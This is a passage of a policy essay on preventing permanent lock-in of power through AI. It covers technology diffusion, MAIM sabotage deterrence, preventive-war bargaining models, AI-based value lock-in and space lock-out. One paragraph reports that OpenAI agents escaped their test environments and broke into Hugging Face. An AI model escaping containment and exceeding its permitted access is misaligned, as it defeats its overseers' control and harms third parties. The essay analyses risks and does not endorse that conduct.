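If the spread of technology keeps a leader from pulling away, governments could make it spread faster. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed this in his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*. Inefficiency and the loss of ideas and skilled people to competitors used to hold large organizations back, and Buterin fears that automation and closed products are weakening both limits. His remedy is to force technology to spread. The European Union already requires a common charging socket for phones, and bans on non-compete agreements let employees take what they know to another firm. Buterin suggests going further by taxing products at a rate that rises with how proprietary they are, and is zero for companies that share their technology.

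The worked example shows how hard this would become as growth speeds up. When the leader has reached size 30, a delay of 20 months leaves the follower at size 5. Cutting the delay to two months would put the follower at 20, close enough to matter. But once the leader reached 300, keeping the follower at two thirds of its size would require a delay of only about six days. A law that required companies to share their technology after a fixed period would therefore work for a while, but fail just when the leader was becoming most dangerous.

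One of Cotra's proposals avoids the delay. Companies would have to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally, and a third party would verify that they did. This would make it much harder for a company to build up a secret workforce of superior AI. Customers would still be unequal, since a buyer with a ninth of another's compute can run only a ninth as many copies. Cotra also wants companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. This would help against a coup by a company, but much less against a head of government who can change the law.

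Diffusion carries a serious risk, because a model that helps a small country defend itself may also help a terrorist group design a weapon. The danger is greatest with open weights, since nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Selling access is safer because the seller can watch for misuse and cut customers off, but it leaves the seller with power over everyone who depends on the service. Buterin proposes pairing diffusion with technology that favors defenders. Without such technology, spreading the most capable systems makes it less likely that one actor takes over, but increases the number of actors who could do something terrible.

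### One AI project or several

Davidson and Hadshar consider the opposite proposal, merging the Western efforts to build AGI into one project. The case for it resembles the case for a guardian. Companies that no longer feared one another could spend more time on safety, and a single project with government help might better protect its models from theft. Merging would also pool compute. Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If each country pooled its own, the American advantage in research speed would grow from about 1.9 times to about 3 times.

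However, Davidson and Hadshar expect China to respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the project's models, so they doubt that merging would reduce the race between the two countries. At home, merging would remove the outsiders best able to notice a hidden loyalty or expose other wrongdoing. It would also bring the project closer to the government, which is how Torges's second large route begins. The government could write checks and balances into the project's charter, but could also remove them. Competing companies have a more dependable reason than a charter to offer access to their systems, because they would lose customers otherwise.

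They tentatively conclude that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with goals of its own at under 10 percent, and a reader who thinks it much higher could reasonably conclude the opposite. Cotra, who also worries about concentrated power, points out that a close race between equal companies leaves each less time to make its systems safe. The events of 2026 give that concern more weight. By Parrack's account, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments over the summer and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations of misconduct by its agents. Several projects under strict common safety rules look better than a merger or an unregulated race, but only if governments can enforce the rules on companies they also want to win.

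### What smaller countries could bargain with

Countries such as Germany, Japan and the Netherlands are unlikely to lead in AI, but they own much of what a leader would need. In May 2026 Forethought published a plan for them titled *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* Davidson's analysis suggests that they have two strong sources of leverage. They provide factories, skilled workers and specialized equipment that would take the United States a long time to replace. And since the United States now produces only about a quarter of world output, its allies may decide whether any bloc produces more than half.

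They could use this position to ask for guaranteed access to the best models, shares in AI companies or a formal say in how the leader uses its systems. They would also be wise to ask for data centers on their own territory, because a promise of access is worth little if the leader can cut that access off.

Both sources of leverage weaken over time. The leader can replace foreign suppliers gradually, without any drop in output, and once its bloc is far ahead of the rest of the world, it could do without its allies too. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. A leader that still needs its suppliers has a reason to sign such an agreement, but the suppliers also need a way to enforce it once the leader no longer needs them.

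## Would fear of a rival's permanent victory bring restraint or attack?

A country that is falling behind in AI can trust the leader's promises, or it can take preventive action, which means attacking or sabotaging its rival while it is still strong enough, to stop the rival from gaining more strength. The threat of preventive action might protect a long reflection by making a bid for permanent control too dangerous to try, but it might also start a war that ends the reflection.

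### Why states that want only safety threaten each other

States can end up in this position even if none of them wants to expand. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase the rabbit, and voicing that doubt makes the others more likely to leave too.

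The security dilemma, which made missile defense dangerous, adds to the distrust. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The British foreign secretary pointed out that no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin, whereas a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain. But Germany could not protect its trade and colonies from the British navy, whatever Britain intended.

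Jervis thinks the dilemma depends most on how much a state would lose if it held back and its rival did not. A state that would lose little can wait. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was an island with stable politics and could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions before responding. Austria had strong powers on every side and might not survive the wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' domestic politics. Americans had a similar disagreement over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get the bomb first, while supporters thought that would make catastrophe almost certain.

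If a rival might win permanently, every power is in Austria's position. A state could escape that position by becoming stronger than all the others, but Jervis warns that the others would then be afraid, since a state that nobody can hurt is free to exploit them. A world guardian raises the same worry.

### When a declining state attacks

Fear alone doesn't explain why rivals fail to make a deal. Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist explanations for war* that war is costly, so there is almost always a settlement that both sides would prefer. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, the stronger has an 80 percent chance of winning it all, and fighting would cost each of them 10. On average, war would leave the stronger with 70 and the weaker with 10. Any division that gives the stronger between 70 and 90 is better for both than war.

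Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight. To get better terms, each side may hide its strength or resolve, so that they misjudge each other. Or one side may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to a race for superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the trouble comes from large, rapid shifts in power. A simplified version of Powell's condition gives the whole stake a value of 1 and uses four quantities:

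- p is the declining state's chance of winning a war now.
- q is its chance of winning later, after power has shifted.
- c is the cost of war to each side.
- d is the weight it puts on the future, between 0 and 1.

The declining state attacks if

p − c > (1 − d) + d(q + c)

The left side is what the declining state can expect from war now. The right side is the most that its rising rival can credibly offer. For the present, the rival can hand over everything, which is worth 1 − d. But once the rival is stronger, it could get 1 − q − c by fighting and won't settle for less, so the declining state can get at most q + c from then on.

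In the following cases the declining state has an even chance of winning now (p = 0.5).

| Case | q | c | d | War now | Best credible peace | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival becomes overwhelming | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.235 | Attack |
| Rival becomes somewhat stronger | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Hold back |
| Rival becomes overwhelming, but war costs more | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.415 | Hold back |
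| Rival becomes overwhelming, but the future matters less | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.575 | Hold back |

With the first row's values for c and d, the decision changes when q is about 0.23. The rising state in that row doesn't want a war either. It could prevent one by binding itself to leave the other state a third of the stake forever. But after power shifts, it would need to give up only 0.15 of the stake to avoid a fight, and both sides know this in advance. So they can end up at war even if neither misunderstands the other or wants conquest.

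Permanence strengthens the motive to attack. A rival that can make its victory permanent will push q down and keep it there. Permanence also raises d, because almost everything at stake then lies in the future. As d approaches 1, the rule becomes p − q > 2c, so the state attacks whenever the fall in its chances exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting. In the first row, the fall is 0.45 and the combined losses are 0.2.

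The damage from war may also be small compared with the harm of a rival's permanent victory. Countries can rebuild after most wars within a generation, but a lock-in may last forever. Powell notes that in one of Fearon's models, a one-time loss from fighting becomes negligible as the states give more weight to the future. This result is uncomfortable for supporters of a long reflection, because the people who care most about the distant future would have the strongest reason to attack. The loss stays large only if war could also do permanent damage, as a nuclear war might.

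The model assumes that leaders know the odds and that a war settles the matter for good. Sabotage that delays a rival for a year settles very little, though the attacker also loses much less than in a war.

Whether a rival's rise provokes an attack also depends on its speed. Fearon analyzed a case in which states bargain over territory that provides military strength, so each concession weakens the side that makes it. In his model, the states never fight as long as a small concession never causes a sudden jump in power. One state makes a series of demands, each of which leaves the other indifferent between fighting and giving in. A rival that rose slowly enough might therefore never provoke an attack, which would preserve peace but not prevent lock-in.

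### What governments did when they could attack

The United States faced a version of this choice between 1945 and 1954. It had the bomb, and it expected the Soviet Union to get one and then build enough to destroy American cities. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. A week later the head of the Air War College, Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week if ordered to.

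In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that such thinking was surprisingly common inside the US government. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a private memorandum whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment. His reasoning was very close to the reasoning in the model.

But the government never attacked. It disowned Matthews's speech, and the Air Force suspended Anderson. The main policy review of 1950 rejected preventive war, partly because many Americans would have found it repugnant and partly because it probably would not have been decisive. The Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. Eisenhower asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left them a ruined continent to govern. At the end of 1954, official policy ruled out preventive war.

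American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one the next month, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later.

Governments have been more willing to attack countries that did not yet have a nuclear bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), studied cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a government attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Governments were more likely to do so when the two countries had fought before, when their interests clashed and when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic.

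The attacks had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concludes that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined weapons program, which was close to success a decade later. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and delayed Iran's program without causing a war.

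In June 2025 Israel went much further, bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites for twelve days and killing leading scientists and commanders. The United States also bombed three of the most important nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire took hold. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by one to two years. But in response Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

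This record suggests that governments attack when the target cannot do them terrible harm in return, and hold back or use deniable sabotage when it can. But the record includes few cases, and none in which leaders had good reason to think that waiting would mean permanent defeat.

### Would a nuclear power have to fear conquest?

Fearon argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, that q could stay high for whichever of the two main AI powers falls behind, because both have nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A country that AI had made a hundred times richer would still face that danger.

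AI could remove the danger of nuclear retaliation only by making possible a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or, in an extreme case, hide bombs inside the attacker's own country. Fearon sees little reason to panic about a rival that builds advanced AI first.

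This argument gives good reason to think that invasion, the outcome leaders probably fear most, is less likely. It is less reassuring about a rival that never invades. A country could keep its borders and its bombs while a rival settled space, set the terms of trade and decided which AI systems everyone depended on. Fearon also relies on the defender adapting in time, and admits that the new weapons and postures could themselves be dangerous.

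Leaders might attack even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that deterrence depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. Mueller compares a government facing a decisive loss in the AI race with Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. But China's leaders might see no reason to attack, because they could let the United States do the expensive research, steal the results and try to make better use of them.

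### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed turning the temptation to attack into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under this system, a government that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. Rivals have a reason to do so because the AI could destroy them whether or not the government kept control of it.

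The threat has several levels, which rivals would climb only as far as necessary:

1. Spies read developers' messages and watch their facilities.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage a training run, for example by corrupting the data, so that the model turns out worse.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy those facilities.
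5. Attacks or threats extend to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the threat already exists, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to defend. An underground data center might take three to five times as long to build as one on the surface, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. To keep the threat from causing a war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments explain the levels to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of something larger. Governments should also build data centers far from cities, improve their cyberweapons so that they don't need missiles, and agree not to fortify their projects, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service, and eventually they might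 share an off-switch.

A government under MAIM must act before its rival succeeds, so it has to rely on a forecast, whereas a nuclear power can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate.

### The objections and the replies

The main objection is that a government could misread its rival's progress and get the forecast wrong. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two ways this could happen. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or they might watch the chips and miss a new algorithm that mattered more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American officials by releasing R1, a model that had needed far less computing than they expected. If progress is very fast, even a correct warning could come too late.

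Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race itself, since governments would spy on one another, misread what they saw and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They argue that openness and inspections would reduce the mistakes, and that the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to accept both. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that governments would be calm without MAIM. But a government that has planned sabotage and announced its willingness to use it will probably act on more of its mistakes than one that has not. Much depends on whether better verification technology is available before a crisis.

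Critics also say that MAIM has no clear red line, a threshold that would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems design their successors without human researchers. David Abecassis objects that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that governments could choose an earlier line if necessary. They also argue that the line need not be precise. American generals, for example, have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how devastating it would have to be.

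The comparison is weaker than it looks. Everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, and most would agree that somebody had crossed a line. But a laboratory can hand its research over to AI one task at a time, without a noticeable change from one day to the next.

AI development is spread over many laboratories and sites, which could make an attack impractical. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced work still needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment in data centers that are too large and hot to hide easily. They add that security at most laboratories is poor and that a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

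For now Hendrycks and Khoja seem to be right about training, because damage to a few sites could ruin the largest run. But once training is finished, the owner can copy the model to many data centers, which makes sabotage far harder. If developers learn to train the best models across many scattered sites, saboteurs will lose their chance during training too.

The last objection is that the threat might cause escalation without deterring anyone. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues pointed out that a government that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. They also feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for any reason to strike. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that sabotage would be as reliable as nuclear retaliation or as easy to trace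 to its source.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't require retaliation or knowing who was responsible, since it works by disabling the project. They add that it can be useful without stopping superintelligence entirely. Small attacks show a determined rival that worse will follow, and protecting against them takes money away from research. If the rival fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate, the others know its intentions and can consider "sober next steps", which include war.

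In the bargaining model, suppose that striking first adds f to either side's chance of winning. If f is larger than c, the loss each side expects from fighting, no division of the stake will satisfy both, because each would rather attack than wait. An attacker loses very little by covert sabotage, so even a small advantage from going first would be enough to cause it. An attacker that fired missiles at a nuclear power could be destroyed in return, so only an enormous advantage would prompt such a strike. The most likely result is frequent hidden sabotage and few open attacks. Sabotage might slow a bid for lock-in, but it would probably not stop a government that was close to success and willing to put up with it.

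### Making an attack pointless

Later work at RAND mostly moves away from threats of sabotage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, watch each other closely and avoid falling far behind. Above all, he wants them to make their societies and AI systems able to survive an attack, for example by dispersing and fortifying data centers. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to deter conflict through resilience and countermeasures to AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is a way to survive the race rather than to win it or slow it down.

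In the bargaining model, resilience makes war less likely by lowering an attacker's chance of success, and guarantees do so by raising what a weaker state can expect from peace. But fortifying data centers contradicts MAIM, under which governments would leave them exposed. It would also protect a project whose owner really is trying to take permanent control.

Whether fear leads to restraint or attack depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country absolute power. But a gradual arrival could still produce a decisive advantage. In the earlier growth example, a lead that stayed at 20 months made one actor six times as large as the other. Resilience would have prevented a war between them but not this gap in size.

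### Two rivals or many

MAIM becomes more sensitive as the number of rivals grows, because one frightened rival is enough to bring an attack. Suppose that each government has a 60 percent chance of recognizing a real bid for dominance and a 5 percent chance each year of mistaking a harmless project for one. Suppose also that the governments judge independently and that any government that sees a threat attacks.

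| Who watches the project | Chance that a real bid brings action | Chance per year of acting against a harmless project |
|---|---|---|
| One government | 60 percent | 5 percent |
| Five governments, any of which may act alone | 99 percent | 23 percent |
| Five governments, two of which must agree | 91 percent | 2 percent |

More watchers make it much harder to hide a bid for dominance, but they also cause many more mistaken attacks unless they have to agree before attacking. Supporters of what they call multi-sovereign deterrence propose a system that would require such agreement. Countries would place most of the world's advanced computing in a few remote, monitored sites under an international body, and members with perhaps 30 percent of the votes could switch a site off. If there were five members with equal votes, any two could do this together. The low threshold would prevent a majority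 from shielding a dangerous project, but no single government could switch a site off alone.

This proposal also addresses the fear that the international body would become a guardian that nobody could remove. If somebody captured the body, countries with suitable missiles could still attack the sites. But if each country may decide for itself whether the body has been captured, the risk of mistakes moves back toward that in the table's second row.

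If any two of five watching governments must agree before acting against a leader, the leader also finds it harder to protect itself. It has to deceive, bribe or disable four governments, rather than the one it would face with a single powerful rival. But real governments are less independent than this example assumes. Allies share intelligence and may make the same mistake, and each may leave the dangerous work of stopping the leader to others, as Qin's opponents did.

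The watchers would also have different motives. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. Each additional nuclear power with little AI of its own would therefore be another government with much to fear and few ways to respond other than war. If one of them acts in secret, the victim may also retaliate against the wrong country, a mistake much less likely when there is only one suspect.

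Even the rule of two looks inadequate over a long reflection. An error rate of 2 percent a year would give about a four in five chance of at least one mistaken attack over 80 years. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to last for years rather than decades, until governments can replace it with arrangements they can verify.

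## Which kinds of lock-in would rivals have no reason or no power to stop?

Deterrence works only if somebody feels threatened. A government that fears losing everything to a rival may sabotage that rival or go to war. But a ruler could lock in the future of a hundred million subjects without taking anything from other countries, parents could lock in their children's values, and a company could quietly take over the asteroids. Rivals' willingness to intervene matters only if someone can make values permanent, which no government has ever done.

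### How AI could keep values fixed

AI systems need not age or lose their instructions, but foreigners, new technology and rebellion have also unsettled governments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence could remove all of these dangers except the foreigners, and that an institution that also dominated the world could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. Its founders might proceed like this:

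1. They store their values in a mind instead of a document. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about a dilemma they never considered. But people could ask an AI that had discussed thousands of hard cases with the founders, or perhaps a digital copy of a founder's brain.
2. They keep many copies and correct each one by comparing it with the rest. Suppose that any copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of being wrong at each check. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With nine, it is wrong about once in 80 million. Copies on several continents would also survive any local disaster.
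3. They guard against drift, since AI systems have to learn and learning might change their values. Before an important decision, the institution starts up several fresh copies of the original mind, presents the facts to each in a different order, and compares the answers. If some argument keeps changing the copies' values, the institution can keep its systems away from that argument.
4. They give all the essential work to AI systems, from producing energy to commanding troops. Strikes and mutinies can then no longer bring the institution down.

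Finnveden and colleagues are confident about the storage but less certain that drift can be controlled. The plan also requires giving AI systems exactly the intended goals, which nobody can yet do reliably. But a ruler would face an easier version of this problem, because AI about as capable as a human would be enough, and a ruler without competitors could use slow, inefficient systems that were simple to check.

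A regime with strong neighbors would find it harder to lock in its values. It could not safely use inferior AI or halt research to keep those values from drifting, because it would fall behind. It also could not stop other countries from building weapons or settling space, which a dominant institution might have to do. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other countries destroyed it. A balance of power therefore preserves the threat of outside intervention, the one old source of instability that AI doesn't remove, but this helps only if other countries choose to intervene.

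### Which moves would threaten a rival

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill lists developments that could make present choices permanent, including AI-run institutions, immortality, designed beings, people rewriting their own values, the end of major inventions, the concentration of global power, and the settlement of space. He expects about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the future will be to be resolved this century, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

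Of these, only the concentration of global power directly threatens every rival. Four other moves might not provoke anyone:

| Move | Would rivals see it in time? | Could they stop it? | Would they have a reason to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regime fixes its own citizens' future | Doubtful: at first it looks like ordinary repression | Hardly, if the regime has nuclear weapons | Seldom |
| People fix their own or their children's values | Mostly not | Only by supervising private life | Almost never |
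| Somebody creates vast numbers of minds with chosen values | They would see the data centers but not the values | Perhaps, by withholding chips | Only if the minds made a rival stronger |
| A country or company takes over unclaimed space | They would see the launches but might mistake the purpose | Yes, at first | Yes, once they understood it |

### Lock-in inside one country

MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to closely imitate his personality and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Such a regime could last indefinitely unless outsiders interfered. It might not need to spy on its people, since it could design later generations to support it. The loyal copies would probably do more to preserve the regime than a long life for Stalin himself. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four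 years longer if nobody aged. Caplan, however, thinks succession was the main cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China.

The United States did not fight for Hungary or Czechoslovakia, where the repression was sudden and public. Other governments would have even less reason to risk war over a slow lock-in inside a nuclear power, and some might welcome it. A regime that can never change is predictable, and if its AI systems were built never to attack anyone, it would be a safer neighbor than a country whose next leader might want a war.

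Governments could also help one another lock in their rule. MacAskill points out that two countries could have their military and police AI enforce a treaty indefinitely, as long as each could verify the other's systems. This might help prevent war by solving the commitment problem, but such a treaty could just as easily protect each government from being overthrown by its own people. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia, which had often fought one another, agreed to act together against revolutions.

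Outsiders have milder means than war. Caplan thinks that seeing a better life abroad helped erode Soviet party members' faith in their system. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests communication tools that are hard to censor, export controls, and keeping the largest American-built data centers out of autocracies. These measures could work while a regime still needs human officials or foreign chips, so other countries would have to use them early. AI officials with the regime's goals could keep serving it even after learning that people abroad were happier.

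### Values chosen for oneself, for children and for machines

People may one day be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences directly. A believer could choose never to doubt again, and a party member could make their loyalty permanent. MacAskill expects people other than extremists to make such changes too, because communities might pressure their members to make themselves incapable of accepting views the community hates. Some of these changes would prevent their own reversal. A person who chose to obey a certain teacher, and to keep wanting to, would not want to undo either choice.

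Parents who could choose their children's values might also end one of the main ways morality improves. The physicist Max Planck thought science advances largely because older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If every generation agreed with the last, a moral error could become permanent without a tyrant and without anyone intending it.

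No foreign government would threaten war over this change, because it would come one family at a time and harm nobody abroad. Many people also think adults have a right to change themselves. A guardian could forbid the change, but only by supervising how people raise their children. Rivalry might even speed it up. If citizens who never doubted their country made it stronger in a crisis, neighboring governments would be tempted to produce such citizens too.

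Digital minds could bring the same change much faster. MacAskill expects the vast majority of the beings that people create to be AIs, with preferences their makers select. Suppose a democracy of 100 million people creates a billion digital citizens and gives each a vote. The original citizens now cast 9 percent of the votes, and whoever chose the newcomers' values can decide every later election. Foreign governments would care how much the new minds could produce and how well they could fight, but would have much less reason to care what the minds valued or whether they suffered.

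### A quiet start in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but American law already allows companies to mine asteroids. *Two commons, one pattern* (Wood, 2026) compares space with the oceans and observes that places belonging to everyone tend to go to whoever first arrives with the means to use them. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives, and MacAskill warns that a country or company that captured enough of it could outgrow all the others without fighting anyone.

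In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Jordan Stone, who studies space governance, describes one way to gain a lead in space before rivals notice. Robots would mine asteroids and use the material to build solar collectors in orbit around the Sun, which would power more mining. To outsiders it would look like an ordinary mining business. The collectors might be only millimeters thick, and those turned edge-on to the Earth would be almost invisible. Stone gives only about a 20 percent chance that somebody could hide the project, and not for long, but a few years might be enough. After four years of growth the collecting area would be about 80 times as large, so a rival would have to spend $40 billion to match a project that started with $500 million.

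Readers of the post raised two good objections. First, anyone who could build self-replicating factories in space could also build them on Earth, so rivals would already be growing as fast as they could and would not wait four years to respond. Second, most of the technology doesn't exist yet, and developing it quickly would take an effort larger than the Apollo program, and that effort would be very hard to hide. A secret grab therefore looks unlikely, but an open one could still succeed if other governments thought the business too small to fight over.

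### Could one country shut the others out?

Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimated the costs of two kinds of lock-out. In a "soft lock-out", the leader takes the most useful orbits and the best sites on the Moon. This would add $49–73 billion to the cost of a comparable presence in space, which is only 5–7 percent of a $1 trillion project. In a "hard lock-out", satellites carrying interceptors destroy rivals' rockets as they launch. Setting up this system would cost $150–390 billion, and running it for 20 years would bring the total to $0.6–1.6 trillion.

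The United States could afford this, and is already planning something similar for missile defense. The program, Golden Dome, would cost an estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes its central element as a large number of interceptors in orbit that can hit missiles while their engines are still burning. *The tragedy of the orbital commons* (Salter, 2026) reports that in September 2026 American officials publicly acknowledged for the first time that the country has weapons in orbit.

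American dominance of space launch makes the plan more plausible. SpaceX carried 2,330 tonnes of payload to orbit in 2025, 81 percent of the world's total, according to Kadoa's *SpaceX Launches More Mass to Orbit Than the Rest of the World* (2026). Forethought's podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses how SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its much larger Starship rocket is in service.

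If everyone else kept launching 537 tonnes a year, SpaceX would have to launch about 53,000 tonnes a year to carry 99 percent of the total. Eastmoney's *全球民商火箭位次出炉* (2026), a Chinese report on the world's rockets, puts the payload on Starship's 14th flight at about 52 tonnes. At that weight, SpaceX would need about a thousand flights a year, compared with the 165 that its Falcon 9 rockets made in 2025.

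Rivals could also fight back. Stone and colleagues consider rivals launching many rockets at once, destroying the interceptors with anti-satellite weapons, and threatening war on Earth. In the RAND paper *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas note a perception that attackers have the advantage in space. If they do, the interceptors would be hard to protect. In the podcast, Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

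Stone and colleagues give three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Power in space simply reflects power on Earth | about 10 percent |
| The leader gains a large lead, but a well-funded rival could still catch up | about 85 percent |
| Hard lock-out gives the leader a decisive advantage | about 5 percent |

These are judgments rather than calculations. Still, if people wanted a long reflection to have a 90 percent chance of lasting, they could accept a total risk of only 10 percent, and a 5 percent chance would use up half of that.

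A hard lock-out would at least alarm other countries early. Interceptors that can destroy a satellite launcher can also destroy a nuclear missile, so China and Russia would have reason to object long before anyone had an industry in space, just as the superpowers had reason to fear each other's missile defenses. Peaceful growth would give them no such warning. They would have to spend heavily to match a lead that nobody had yet used against them, and the lead would grow while they hesitated.

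The last chance to intervene could also pass very quickly. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. Nothing launched later could realistically catch them. MacAskill therefore suggests agreeing now on limits that would take effect automatically, for example when the space economy reaches 1 percent of the Earth's economy. Stone and colleagues put the current figure at about 0.6 percent, but most of that comes from services such as communications and navigation, so the trigger may need a narrower definition.

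### When the first division becomes permanent

Settlers might be able to keep whatever star systems they reached first if there were defense dominance, meaning that holding something requires far fewer resources than seizing or destroying it. On Earth, defense dominance has always been temporary because someone eventually invented a better way to attack, as happened with castles. But there may come a point when no major inventions are left to make. MacAskill argues that if star systems were still much easier to defend than to conquer at that point, their owners could keep them indefinitely.

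The first division of territory would then decide almost everything that followed. If whoever arrived first became the owner, the countries or companies that were strongest at the time would stay strongest. If governments auctioned the stars, the richest bidders would keep their advantage. Governments could try to divide the stars fairly, but a mistake about what was fair would also be permanent.

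The defensive advantage that protects peaceful communities also protects tyrants. Suppose that 20 equal powers hold one star system each, and that conquering a system takes 20 times the resources needed to defend it. Even if 19 of the powers unite, they cannot conquer a peaceful community, nor can they free millions of subjects from a ruler who tortures them.

Without defense dominance, however, the peaceful community would lose its protection, and one power might conquer all the others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* mentions speculative and possibly worse dangers, in which a single reckless civilization could destroy every other one within its reach.

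### Are many lock-ins better than one?

Supporters of decentralization can reply that twenty permanent regimes are less bad than one. MacAskill gives reasons besides the lack of outside pressure to fear a global dictator in particular. People who seize that much power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. A global dictator also never has to listen to opposing views and has nobody with different values to trade with.

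Having many rulers also makes it more likely that at least one has good values. Suppose each ruler independently has a 20 percent chance of having good values and a 5 percent chance of inflicting massive suffering.

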